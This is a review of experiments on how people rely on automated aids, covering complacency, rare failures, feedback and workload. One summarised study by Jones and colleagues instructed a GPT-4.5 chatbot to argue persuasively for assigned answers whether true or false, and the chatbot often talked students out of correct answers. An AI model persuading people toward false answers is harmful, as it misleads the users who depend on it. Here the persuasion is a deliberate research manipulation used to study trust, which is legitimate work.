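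Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had opened the readings without absorbing them, so in the second experiment they stopped the simulation after the wrong diagnosis and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis this time, 5 had opened all the necessary readings, and 4 of these could not report them correctly. Three gave the value that would have fitted the aid's wrong answer. Checking had become a routine done without much attention. Such a routine takes many trials to form, so a one-shot experiment is unlikely to reveal it.

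People do miss first failures, but how often is much less certain. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the same simulation in which between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The rate is uncertain partly because each person supplies only one yes or no. Nine people out of 44 accepting a wrong diagnosis is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 35 per cent.

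In experiments by Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), participants monitored an automated system that failed once during the session, either early or late. Fewer people caught the late failure. This fits a long line of vigilance research in which people become worse at noticing rare signals the longer they keep watch. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) extended the test to three sessions, in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring its displays.

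The late failures in Molloy and Parasuraman's study were harder to catch, yet a longer run of successes made no clear difference to the engineering students. The difference between the tasks may explain this. An alarm and a diagnosis about every six minutes kept the students busy, and the wrong diagnosis came with an alarm like any other. In a monitoring task like Molloy and Parasuraman's, nothing prompts people to look when the automation fails. Much of the work that worries safety researchers, such as standing watch on a ship, is closer to monitoring.

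Experiencing one failure does not always help people respond to the next. In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions and reacted more slowly to a failure that directly followed another than to the first. People with better working memory and sustained attention had an advantage, especially on the second failure, which suggests participants were still occupied with the first. A failure an hour later, when the person is wary but no longer busy, is probably easier to handle.

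The failure rate seemed to make little difference in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019). In that experiment, 96 people watched three automated displays at once. The displays were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable, and participants caught failures about equally well on all three. They also spread their attention almost evenly, and the researchers think they formed one level of trust for the whole system. The result is little evidence of how people would handle an aid that fails once a month, because failures kept occurring on one display or another, and even the best display was wrong once in 20 times.

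### What a rare failure costs the experimenter

Suppose an aid errs at random, on average once in 1,000 decisions. The chance that it makes no errors in a session of 200 trials is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, so only about 18 per cent of participants would see it fail. An aid that is 75 per cent reliable would fail about 50 times in the same session. The table shows how many participants a researcher would need for 100 of them to experience at least one failure, if failures are left to chance.

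| Aid's reliability | Expected failures in 200 trials | Chance of at least one | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 | almost certain | 100 |
| 90% | 20 | almost certain | 100 |
| 99% | 2 | 87% | about 116 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% | about 552 |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 2% | about 5,050 |

Researchers can plant a failure near the end of the session, as Manzey and colleagues did, so that everyone experiences one. The experiment is still expensive, because a person can be surprised for the first time only once. Suppose 20 per cent of people miss the first failure with one display and 10 per cent with another. A researcher would need about 200 people for each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. At the €70 that Manzey and colleagues paid each student, the comparison would cost €28,000 in payments alone, and every participant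 would need training first. Their second experiment used 88 students for three days each and yielded 11 accepted errors to analyse.

When failures are frequent, an experiment needs far fewer participants and trials to collect many responses to them. Forty people who each complete 200 trials with a 75 per cent reliable aid produce about 2,000 responses to failures. Only 40 of those are to a first failure, and the other 1,960, or 98 per cent, come from people who already know that the aid makes mistakes. Averaging them gives a precise estimate of how people handle an aid they know to be poor.

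Frequent failures also change how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a person loses one point for each check, which always reveals an error, and 100 points for each undetected error. With an aid that is 75 per cent reliable, each check prevents an average loss of 25 points, so people should check every time. With an aid that errs once in 1,000 decisions, each check prevents an average loss of a tenth of a point, so they should hardly ever check. A participant who checks constantly in the first case and an operator who rarely checks in the second may be following the same rule. The laboratory result would then show something about how people weigh checks against errors, but it would poorly predict how often the operator checks. The operator would be complacent only if an undetected error were more than 1,000 times as bad as a check, as it easily could be on a ship or in a hospital.

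The pace of failures differs between the laboratory and real work as much as their number does. Schuler and Yang's aid was wrong 20 times in about 17 minutes of trials, or about once every 50 seconds. Someone who makes 100 decisions a day with an aid that errs once in 1,000 would see an error about once every two working weeks.

### Rare targets

In many laboratory detection tasks, the target is also far more common than it is at work. About half the Fort Sill slides showed a soldier. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that standard laboratory searches have a target on half the trials, while breast screening in North America involves three or four cancers for every 1,000 women.

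Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. In their artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of trials with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the share of targets people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Other researchers have found this low-prevalence effect in searches as simple as looking for a T among Ls. When targets appear on a tenth of trials or fewer, untrained searchers may miss 40 per cent or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when these became rare.

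Researchers have offered several explanations for why people miss rare targets more often. One is that people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it before they can stop themselves. If this were the only cause, the effect would largely be an artefact of how laboratory experiments collect responses. Another is that people stop searching too early. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how searchers who seldom find anything inspect less of each image before moving on. Something similar seems to happen in clinics, where eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of radiologists' misses to never having looked at the area around the cancer. A third explanation is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 members of the public who searched for targets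 present on either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and concluded that people missed the rare ones mainly because their attention had drifted. Early stopping and drifting attention could both affect a radiologist at the end of a long list at least as much as a volunteer.

The effect is hard to eliminate. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. An ordinary experiment in which half the trials contain a target and participants are told how they did resembles that remedy applied throughout the session. Its participants will probably find more targets than people who do the same search in their normal work, and they may also report more targets that aren't there.

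In an experiment with an automated aid, the share of targets also determines how likely each type of message from the aid is to be correct. The 90 per cent detector from Fort Sill is an example, if we assume that it is equally accurate whether or not a soldier is present.

| | Soldier on half the slides | Soldier on one slide in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that are correct | 90% | 8% |
| All-clears that are correct | 90% | 99.9% |
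| Soldiers the detector misses per 1,000 slides | 50 | 1 |

The detector and its reliability are the same in both columns. A student who believed every alarm would be right nine times in ten, but a sentry who did so would be wrong eleven times in twelve and would soon learn to doubt the alarm. The sentry would also learn that silence almost always means nothing is there, so it would be very hard to catch the one soldier the detector misses in 1,000 slides. Targets are rare and the detector's failures to report them are rarer still, and each makes the sentry more likely to miss that soldier. The Fort Sill students, by contrast, met such failures about every 20 slides.

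An experimenter could use the values in the second column, but each person would then need to see 1,000 slides for the detector to miss one soldier on average. Some researchers have instead placed test cases in people's live work, which already includes long uneventful stretches.

### What a session is too short to show

Lee and Moray's three two-hour sessions total six hours, less than one working shift, and most of the other experiments are shorter. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of experience they studied usually develop over months and years at work, but that they had to produce them in a couple of hours. They find it difficult to say how this changed the strength of the effects.

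Adding trials does not make the experience more like months of use. Someone who has worked with an aid for a year has used it on good days and bad ones, heard colleagues complain about it, and perhaps seen the supplier update it. A participant has used the aid in one continuous run, after learning about it an hour earlier, and knows the session will soon be over. Knowing that the end is near can itself affect results. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues told everyone to expect five blocks, although no group completed more than four, so that nobody could anticipate the end.

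The boredom of real work is also difficult to reproduce in an experiment. Three hundred trials can be tedious, but participants have to respond on each one, whereas an officer on watch may go for hours with nothing to respond to. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people's minds wandered even though they had a new image to search on every trial and a target appeared on one in ten. Attention seems unlikely to hold up better on a quiet night at sea, though an officer who feels responsible for a crew may have stronger reasons to stay alert than a volunteer.

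Loss of skill takes the longest to develop. The NASA slides give the example of pilots, who fly less well by hand after years of leaving it to the automation. Manzey and colleagues tested for a similar loss by having students return to manual work after two hours with an aid. Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions were better at keeping the capsule's oxygen within limits than they had been at the start. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse. All three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence of lost skill weak and suspect that it understates what happens in real work. The students had learned to control the capsule only the day before, so the most automated aid mainly stopped its users from improving. A pilot who has relied on automation for ten years may instead lose a skill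 that was once secure, and the experiment cannot show how quickly that happens.

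## What happens when participants are not told whether they were right?

People who use an aid repeatedly learn how good it is only by finding out which of its answers were right. Laboratory participants often find out at once. Schuler and Yang's students, for example, saw how they had done after every ten-second trial. At work, ground-truth feedback (information after a decision about what the right answer was) tends to be slower and patchier. Researchers who want to imitate this often give no feedback, which can determine whether participants distinguish a good aid from a bad one.

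### Why researchers remove feedback

The outcomes of some decisions take years to appear. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give college admission, long-term investment and matchmaking as examples. By the time anyone knows the outcome, the decision-maker may have forgotten what the aid advised, and the supplier may have changed the aid.

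Other outcomes never occur because the decision prevents them. A college that rejects an applicant will not see how that student would have done, so nobody can tell whether the model's recommendation to reject was right.

Outcomes can also have several causes. A job application written with a chatbot's help may fail because of the letter, or because somebody better applied. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, add that some questions people ask chatbots, such as historical or personal ones, never get a definite answer. People also mostly ask chatbots about things they do not already know, which makes it hard for them to notice errors themselves.

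### When feedback comes and what it covers

When experimenters do give feedback, its timing determines what participants can learn. Feedback during unaided training teaches them the task and how good they are at it, but nothing about the aid. Feedback after each aided trial shows whether the aid was right on that case, so participants can also learn which kinds of case it gets wrong. A running total of errors shows how good the aid is overall but not where it fails.

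Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, told participants whether each answer was right only during training. Seventy adults from a Canadian university, with an average age of 20, played a naval commander searching sonar images of the seafloor for mines. After a training block without automated help, they completed four more blocks. In two of these, an automated system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The system was right on 83 per cent of images in both blocks, but it raised a false alarm on 12 per cent of the mine-free images in one and 24 per cent in the other, where fewer missed mines offset the extra false alarms. The researchers told only one of the two groups of participants the false-alarm rate beforehand.

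The uninformed group became more willing to report a mine when the system did, although mines were no more common. The informed group hardly changed, and trusted the system more. Without feedback, people can't easily tell a false alarm from a mine they have overlooked, so the uninformed participants understandably came to follow the system more. Telling participants a single figure in advance seems to have prevented much of this.

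The system did not make participants more accurate. They got 81 or 82 per cent of images right with it, and 84 per cent in their second unaided block. Under the standard signal-detection model, a person and an aid that are each about this accurate could reach about 92 per cent together, if their errors were independent and the person weighed the two sources perfectly. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found a similar shortfall among 127 people, which was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. Knocton and colleagues had no aided block with feedback, so their experiment can't show whether feedback would have removed the shortfall in their results.

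Participants' accuracy rose without feedback, from 70 per cent in the first unaided block to 84 per cent in the second. This may have been practice, but they had also worked with the system between the two blocks and may have learned from its rectangles what a mine looks like. People can learn a task from an aid even when they get no feedback on the aid's accuracy. If that happened here, they will tend to have picked up its mistakes too.

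The soldier-detection researchers showed students a running total of their own errors and the detector's. Disuse fell when students saw that the detector had made fewer errors, but most still staked their cafeteria coupons on their own answers. The total did not show which slides the detector got right when the student was wrong. Feedback after each slide would have shown this, though it might not have made students more willing to rely on the detector. Failures tend to change trust more than successes do, so seeing a good aid's errors one at a time may reduce trust in it more than seeing a total would.

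### What agreement with an aid reveals

People without feedback can still compare the aid's answers with their own. How much they can learn this way depends on how good they are themselves. Suppose every question has two options. The person is right with probability h and the aid with probability a, and their errors are independent, so an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree if both are right, which has probability ha, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − h)(1 − a), because two wrong answers to a two-option question are the same answer. So:

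P(agree) = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

For a person who is right 80 per cent of the time:

- with an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, P(agree) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- with an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time, P(agree) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The two aids differ by 30 percentage points in accuracy but only 18 points in agreement, so agreement is a weaker guide to which aid a person has. To identify the aid with a one-in-twenty risk of error, someone would need about 20 questions if they saw whether the aid was right each time, but about 75 if they could only count agreements.

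Whether this person should defer to the aid when they disagree depends on which aid they have. The 90 per cent aid is right in 69 per cent of disagreements, so they should defer to it, but the 60 per cent aid is right in only 27 per cent, so they should keep their own answer.

People who treat their own answers as the truth will also take 74 per cent agreement to mean that the aid is 74 per cent accurate, when it is really 90 per cent accurate. Even a perfect aid would seem to them to be wrong one time in five. The 60 per cent aid would seem 56 per cent accurate, a much smaller underestimate, so these people underestimate the best aids most.

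Agreement no longer indicates the aid's accuracy if the person is only guessing. When h = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 for any value of a. If the person is worse than chance, as people can be on trick questions, a better aid agrees with them less often.

| Person's accuracy | Agreement with an aid that is 90% accurate | Agreement with an aid that is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 56% |
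| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

Agreement with an aid is a better guide to its accuracy when questions have more options, because a person and an aid that are both wrong will often give different answers. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly over the three incorrect ones, a person who is right half the time would agree with the better aid on 47 per cent of questions and with the worse one on 37 per cent.

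Independence is the assumption most likely to fail at work, where the same cases tend to be hard for people and for software. If both are wrong on a share w of all questions, the general formula is:

P(agree) = h + a − 1 + 2w

Suppose the person is right 80 per cent of the time and an aid is right 60 per cent of the time. If the aid repeats all of the person's errors and adds some of its own, w is 0.2 and the two agree on 80 per cent of questions. The much better aid, whose errors are independent of the person's, agrees with the person on only 74 per cent. Anyone who chose between the aids by how often they agreed with the person would therefore choose the less accurate one.

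Lu and Yin tested whether people judge a model this way. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their date again. For each of 30 cases, they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. A correct answer on one randomly chosen case earned them an extra dollar, but nobody learned whether any prediction was right.

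People in a pilot study had felt sure of their answers on the first 20 cases. The majority had been right on 14 of them, and every version of the model was also right on 14. The versions differed in how many of the majority's six errors they shared. One shared none and agreed with the majority on 40 per cent of the cases, another shared three and agreed on 70 per cent, and another shared all six and agreed on every case.

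On the last ten cases, which people typically felt unsure about, all the versions made identical predictions. Participants nevertheless followed the model more, whether it was right or wrong, if it had agreed with them more before. They also thought it more accurate, competent and understandable. Reliance differed moderately between the versions with the highest and lowest agreement, by about a third to a half of a standard deviation depending on the measure. Unfortunately, the version with the lowest agreement could have helped most, because it was right every time the majority was wrong, while the version people relied on most could not have corrected any of the majority's errors.

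A little feedback changed this. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 per cent of them. From then on, participants relied more on the model with the higher figure, and how often it had agreed with them had no reliable effect. If anything, they relied slightly less on the 80 per cent model when it had agreed with them often. This may be noise, but it would also be sensible. If the model was right on 80 per cent of the cases, a participant who agreed with it on half of them was right on at most 70 per cent and has good reason to defer to it, whereas one who agreed with it on 80 per cent might have been right every time.

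A third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model, again without feedback. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about lowered people's reliance on it, but only if they had also felt sure on the cases where they agreed. This result is less certain, because the groups ended up with different levels of agreement and Lu and Yin left out 94 of the 402 participants to even out those levels.

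In all three experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the model's. An operator at work who sees the aid's answer first will probably lean towards it. They will then seem to agree with the aid more often than if they had answered independently, which could give a poor aid a good reputation.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested how well people learn about an AI adviser, with and without feedback, when its record is extremely clear. Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were tricky, and average accuracy in the first two experiments was 49 per cent. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

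The chatbot ran on GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer they had assigned, true or not. Participants knew the chatbot only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two and an unhelpful adviser in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the participant changed their mind.

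The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the right answer after each conversation, but another 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the students had felt very unsure about, and the adviser's answer to it was true for about half of them. Experiment 3 dropped the mixed adviser and assigned feedback at random among 420 students, which makes for a fairer comparison because the first two experiments had taken place at different times. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, which made persuasion much harder.

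| Share persuaded in the fifth conversation | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, without feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who got feedback relied much more on the adviser that had been right. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The unhelpful adviser's 10-point lead in the last row is not reliable, since each group had only about 50 students.

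Even with feedback, students in Experiment 1 did not fully adjust to the adviser's record. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent of students would have switched answers by chance, given how unsure they were, but 61 per cent switched when the adviser had been wrong four times out of four. Persuasion fell to a level not clearly above chance only in Experiment 3, where students were confident of their answer and had seen the adviser fail every time.

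Feedback also mattered when the AI could not hold a conversation. Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint from an "experimental AI assistant" naming an answer. With feedback, 25 per cent followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6 per cent if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. People followed hints less than they followed a chatbot that could argue, but they needed feedback just as much to tell good hints from bad ones.

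Feedback left students more exposed to a good adviser's first error. In Experiment 3, the helpful adviser gave its first wrong answer in the fifth conversation. It talked 67 per cent of students out of a right answer if feedback had confirmed its perfect record, compared with 38 per cent of those who had received no feedback. Feedback also raised reliance on the helpful adviser about as much as it lowered reliance on the unhelpful one. That is a little hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained, although the first two experiments fit that account well.

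The agreement formula explains part of what happened without feedback. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had got two right and two wrong, all with high confidence. A helpful adviser agreed with the student's two right answers and an unhelpful one agreed with the two wrong answers, so every student saw two agreements and two disagreements. This is the case of h = 0.5, in which students cannot judge an adviser by counting agreements. The researchers designed it this way to rule out agreement as a source of information. But a professional who is right 80 per cent of the time would agree with an always-right adviser on 80 per cent of questions and with an always-wrong one on 20 per cent, and would soon notice the difference.

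Earlier work on human advisers found that people could learn how good an adviser was without feedback. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, which Jones and colleagues discuss, people guessed the dates of historical events with an adviser's help. Anyone who knows roughly when an event happened can recognize a bad adviser from a wildly wrong date. But a wrong answer to a two-option question rarely looks absurd, and when it does, a fluent chatbot can still make it seem reasonable.

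The students in Experiment 2 showed some awareness of the adviser's errors. In the first four conversations, the helpful adviser persuaded them in 83 per cent of disagreements and the unhelpful one in only 53 per cent. Afterwards they also rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet they still deferred to the unhelpful adviser on the fifth question, which they felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A questionnaire alone would have made the students look better calibrated than they were.

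Several features of these experiments limit how far the results generalise. All the students in the three experiments came from psychology courses at one American university, and nobody paid them for correct answers. They had only five conversations, averaging little more than a minute each in Experiment 1, which gives little basis for predicting behaviour over months of use. One adviser was always wrong, which no real aid is. The mixed adviser is more realistic, but in Experiment 1 the evidence that students relied on it less than on the helpful one was weaker. In a fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and an older group of adults recruited online, feedback again led people to rely more on a helpful chatbot than on a mixed one (90 against 55 per cent). That experiment had no group without feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn without it comes only from the students.

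### Why no feedback at all can be unrealistic too

Few jobs give people as little feedback as Experiment 2 did. An operator who checks an alarm usually finds out whether it was false. A miss may be discovered much later, through an accident or a complaint, or not at all, so operators often learn more about an aid's false alarms than about its misses. Experiments that give feedback on every trial or on none do not reproduce that imbalance, which could affect compliance with alarms quite differently from reliance on the aid's silence.

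Small amounts of feedback also add up. Suppose someone makes 100 decisions a day with an aid and an auditor checks one in every hundred. Over a year of 220 working days, the person learns whether 220 decisions were right, which is more feedback than many experiments with full feedback provide. But they get it weeks late and may no longer remember why they accepted the aid's answer.

People at work who doubt a chatbot's answer can also look it up or ask a colleague. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so, which was necessary for a clean experiment. At work, though, how much feedback people get depends partly on how much they already rely on the aid, because someone who trusts it completely never checks its answers and so never discovers that it is worse than they thought.

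Colleagues and reference books can also be wrong. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback they gave participants was either authoritative or absent, whereas feedback in ordinary life may be indirect and come from sources that people only partly trust.

In real work, people may learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions, and this partial feedback can mislead them in a way that neither full feedback nor no feedback does. Suppose a fraud-detection aid flags 100 payments out of 1,000, and 60 of these are fraudulent. It passes the other 900, of which 9 are fraudulent. An analyst who follows every recommendation sees outcomes only for the 900 payments that go through, because a blocked payment has no outcome, and on those the aid is right 99 per cent of the time. This feedback is accurate, but it gives the analyst no way of discovering that 40 of the 100 blocked payments were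 legitimate.

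## What does a secondary task change?

Most people who use an aid at work have other things to do, which is often why they have the aid. The fraud analyst, for example, could check some of the blocked payments to find out how often the aid was wrong, but other payments are waiting. Many laboratory participants have only the aided task. To make an experiment more like a job, researchers often add a secondary task for participants to do at the same time, and this can reverse the result. In the best-known experiments on complacency, people missed many of an automated system's failures when they had other work to do, but had little trouble catching them when they didn't.

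### Creating load and measuring spare attention

Some researchers add a secondary task to create workload, so that it competes with the aid for attention as radio calls compete with a pilot's instruments. Others use it to measure spare attention. They ask participants to put the aided task first and give the secondary task whatever attention is left, so a better score on the secondary task suggests the aided task has become less demanding.

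These uses conflict because a task that creates load has to draw attention away from the aided task, while a task that measures spare attention must not. Suppose steering is the secondary task, and a participant steers less accurately once the aid starts to fail. As a measure, this suggests that the participant is checking the aid more. But steering less carefully also reduces the participant's load, so the rest of the session no longer tests the aid under the load the experimenter intended.

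Schuler and Yang's joystick task shows how ambiguous a secondary task score can be. Students' joystick scores rose as they checked the photographs less. The aid may have freed their attention, or they may have diverted attention from checks they should have made. They may also have got better with the joystick.

Recording where people look avoids some of this ambiguity. In Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, participants flew a simulated drone and searched the ground while an automated system checked the aircraft's condition. Flying and searching supplied the workload, and the researchers measured attention by tracking eye movements.

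### The experiments that established complacency

Much of the evidence on workload comes from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which Comstock and Arnegard published at NASA in 1990. It puts several simplified cockpit tasks on one computer screen. In tracking, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. In fuel management, they switch pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level, though pumps sometimes fail. In system monitoring, they watch four temperature and pressure gauges and press a key when a pointer moves out of range. An experimenter can automate any of these three tasks.

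Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, automated the monitoring and left people to do the tracking and fuel management by hand. An earlier report from the same laboratory, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues' *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), describes a multitask experiment of this design in more detail. Its 24 participants worked for twelve ten-minute blocks, and 16 faults appeared on the gauges in each block. The automation corrected either 14 of them (87.5 per cent) or 9 (56.25 per cent), and participants had ten seconds to catch each of the others. Reliability stayed at one of these levels for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the rest.

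Participants whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80 per cent of its failures after the fourth block. Those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer, and whether that reliability was high or low made no significant difference. The gap between the two groups was significant from the second block on. The researchers switched the automation off for the last two blocks. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did worse than the other group, although both had detected faults about equally well by hand at the start.

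When monitoring was the only task, however, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. The poor performance therefore can't have come from constant reliability alone, and must also have depended on people having other tasks to do.

A low detection rate does not by itself mean that many faults go uncorrected. Suppose one person catches 30 per cent of the faults that the 87.5 per cent automation leaves, and another catches 80 per cent of those that the 56.25 per cent automation leaves. The share of all faults that somebody or something corrects is then:

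0.875 + 0.125 × 0.30 = 91.25%

0.5625 + 0.4375 × 0.80 = 91.25%

The two do equally well until the automation stops working. If each continues to catch the same share of faults as before, the first then corrects 30 per cent of them and the second 80 per cent. The blocks with the automation switched off therefore matter more for safety than the ordinary ones, although they made up only a sixth of the session.

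### A single-task comparison

Researchers had already found little sign of complacency when people had no competing work. In Thackray and Touchstone's *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), 40 students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar display for two hours. They had to notice when two aircraft on the same flight path were at the same altitude. Half had a computer aid that pointed out 22 of the 24 such pairs. It missed one early in the session and one near the end.

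The researchers expected students with the aid to grow dependent on it and miss more of these conflicts. Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, and students without it caught 36 of the same 40. The aid did slow students down at its first failure. They took 28 seconds on average to notice it, compared with 14 seconds for the unaided group. By the second failure, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant.

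It is tempting to put the contrast with the battery down to workload alone, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

| | Multitask battery experiment | Thackray and Touchstone |
|---|---|---|
| Competing work | Tracking and fuel management | None on a separate display |
| Failures by the automation | 12 or 42 an hour | 1 an hour |
| Time allowed to catch one | 10 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Emphasis of the instructions | Focus on the other two tasks, but supervise the automation | Backing up the aid is an important part of the job |

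With a time limit of ten seconds instead of 90, many of the students' slow detections would have counted as misses, and the aid's effect at the first failure might have shown up in the detection rate. The students also had to watch the same aircraft labels for lost altitude readings, which the aid did not do for them, and this probably kept them looking in the right place. A secondary task may therefore protect against complacency if it requires people to look at the same information as the aid.

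The instructions may matter even more. Thackray and Touchstone suspected that their students paid attention because they saw themselves as the aid's backup. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the monitoring was automated. A participant who followed this instruction closely would miss failures, so it seems unfair to attribute all of those misses to complacency.

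### Is it rational to look less?

The usual explanation is that people have limited attention and direct it where it is most useful. When monitoring is their only task, they lose nothing by looking at the gauges, so even a very small chance of finding a failure makes looking worthwhile. When they also have to track a target, it drifts every time they look at the gauges.

In the battery task, a failure stays on the screen for ten seconds. If someone looks at the gauges every T seconds, where T is at least 10, and takes in all four at a glance, the chance of catching any one failure is 10/T.

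| Time between looks | Looks in ten minutes | Failures caught with 87.5% automation | Failures caught with 56.25% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 |
| 20 seconds | 30 | 1 of 2 | 3.5 of 7 |
| 40 seconds | 15 | 0.5 of 2 | 1.75 of 7 |

Someone who looks every 10 seconds instead of every 20 makes 30 extra looks in ten minutes. With those looks they catch one more failure if they have the better automation, and three or four more if they have the worse. Catching only half the failures might therefore be a sensible policy with the better automation.

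On this rational reading, people with constantly good automation should look least and catch the smallest share of its failures, while those with constantly poor automation should look most. People whose automation varies can't be sure which kind of block they are in, so they should look at a rate in between, even during the good blocks. The 1992 results do not fit this reading, because participants with constantly poor automation had seven failures to catch in every block yet did no better than those who had two.

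The researchers preferred an explanation based on mindset. They reasoned that when automation behaves the same way every time, people decide early how good it is and stop questioning it, whereas varying performance keeps them open to changing their minds.

Bagheri and Jamieson, whose paper appears in Vincenzi's *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (2004), repeated the experiment with an eye tracker and six people in each of four groups, and got a different result. Only the group with constantly good automation detected failures poorly. The group with constantly poor automation did about as well as the two whose automation varied, which is much closer to what the rational reading predicts. They thought the discrepancy probably came from a difference in procedure, since they could not find every detail of the original.

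Eye tracking showed that the group with constantly good automation went longer between looks at the gauges. Across the experiment, longer gaps were associated with lower detection (a correlation of −.57), consistent with the table. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but with so few people the test had only about a 30 per cent chance of finding a difference. People who trusted the automation more tended to catch fewer failures. But the group that caught the fewest also had the least confidence in its own monitoring, which is not what one would expect of people who are complacent in the everyday sense.

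Bagheri and Jamieson's data also pose a problem for the rational reading. If people looked away from the gauges because their attention was more useful elsewhere, they should have done better at tracking or fuel management. But the groups did not differ significantly on either task, nor did the groups in the 1992 experiment. The people who looked less seem to have gained nothing from it, unless the gain was too small to detect in such small groups.

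Whether someone checks automation too rarely depends on what they give up by checking and how serious a missed failure is. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to looks and misses in a multitask flight simulation and calculates the best strategy. With these penalties, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, so the penalty for a miss must be large enough to justify the extra looks even when failures are few. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with consistently good automation used a strategy that incurred larger penalties than the others' did, but became more efficient over time.

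By this standard, these people were complacent, especially early on. This is nearly the opposite of the usual account, in which long experience of good automation makes people careless. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, too, the gap in looking grew over the first three blocks and then narrowed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. These results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, though two hours with a simulation is weak evidence about the effects of practice.

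### The 70 per cent threshold

Workload also affects how reliable an aid has to be before it helps. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from experiments on diagnostic automation, which detects or identifies a problem for the operator. They found that operators performed better with the automation than without it when its reliability was above roughly 70 per cent, and worse when it was below. Reliability affected performance more when workload was high.

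A simple model explains both findings. Take the invented student who copies an aid on some cases without regard to whether it is right. If the student is right with probability h unaided, the aid with probability a, and the student copies it on a share c of cases, the student's accuracy is:

(1 − c)h + ca = h + c(a − h)

The aid helps only if its accuracy, a, is greater than the person's own accuracy, h, whatever the value of c. The break-even point is therefore h. A value of 70 per cent would be typical for the tasks researchers have studied, but it would have no special significance for other jobs. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time could make an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time less accurate.

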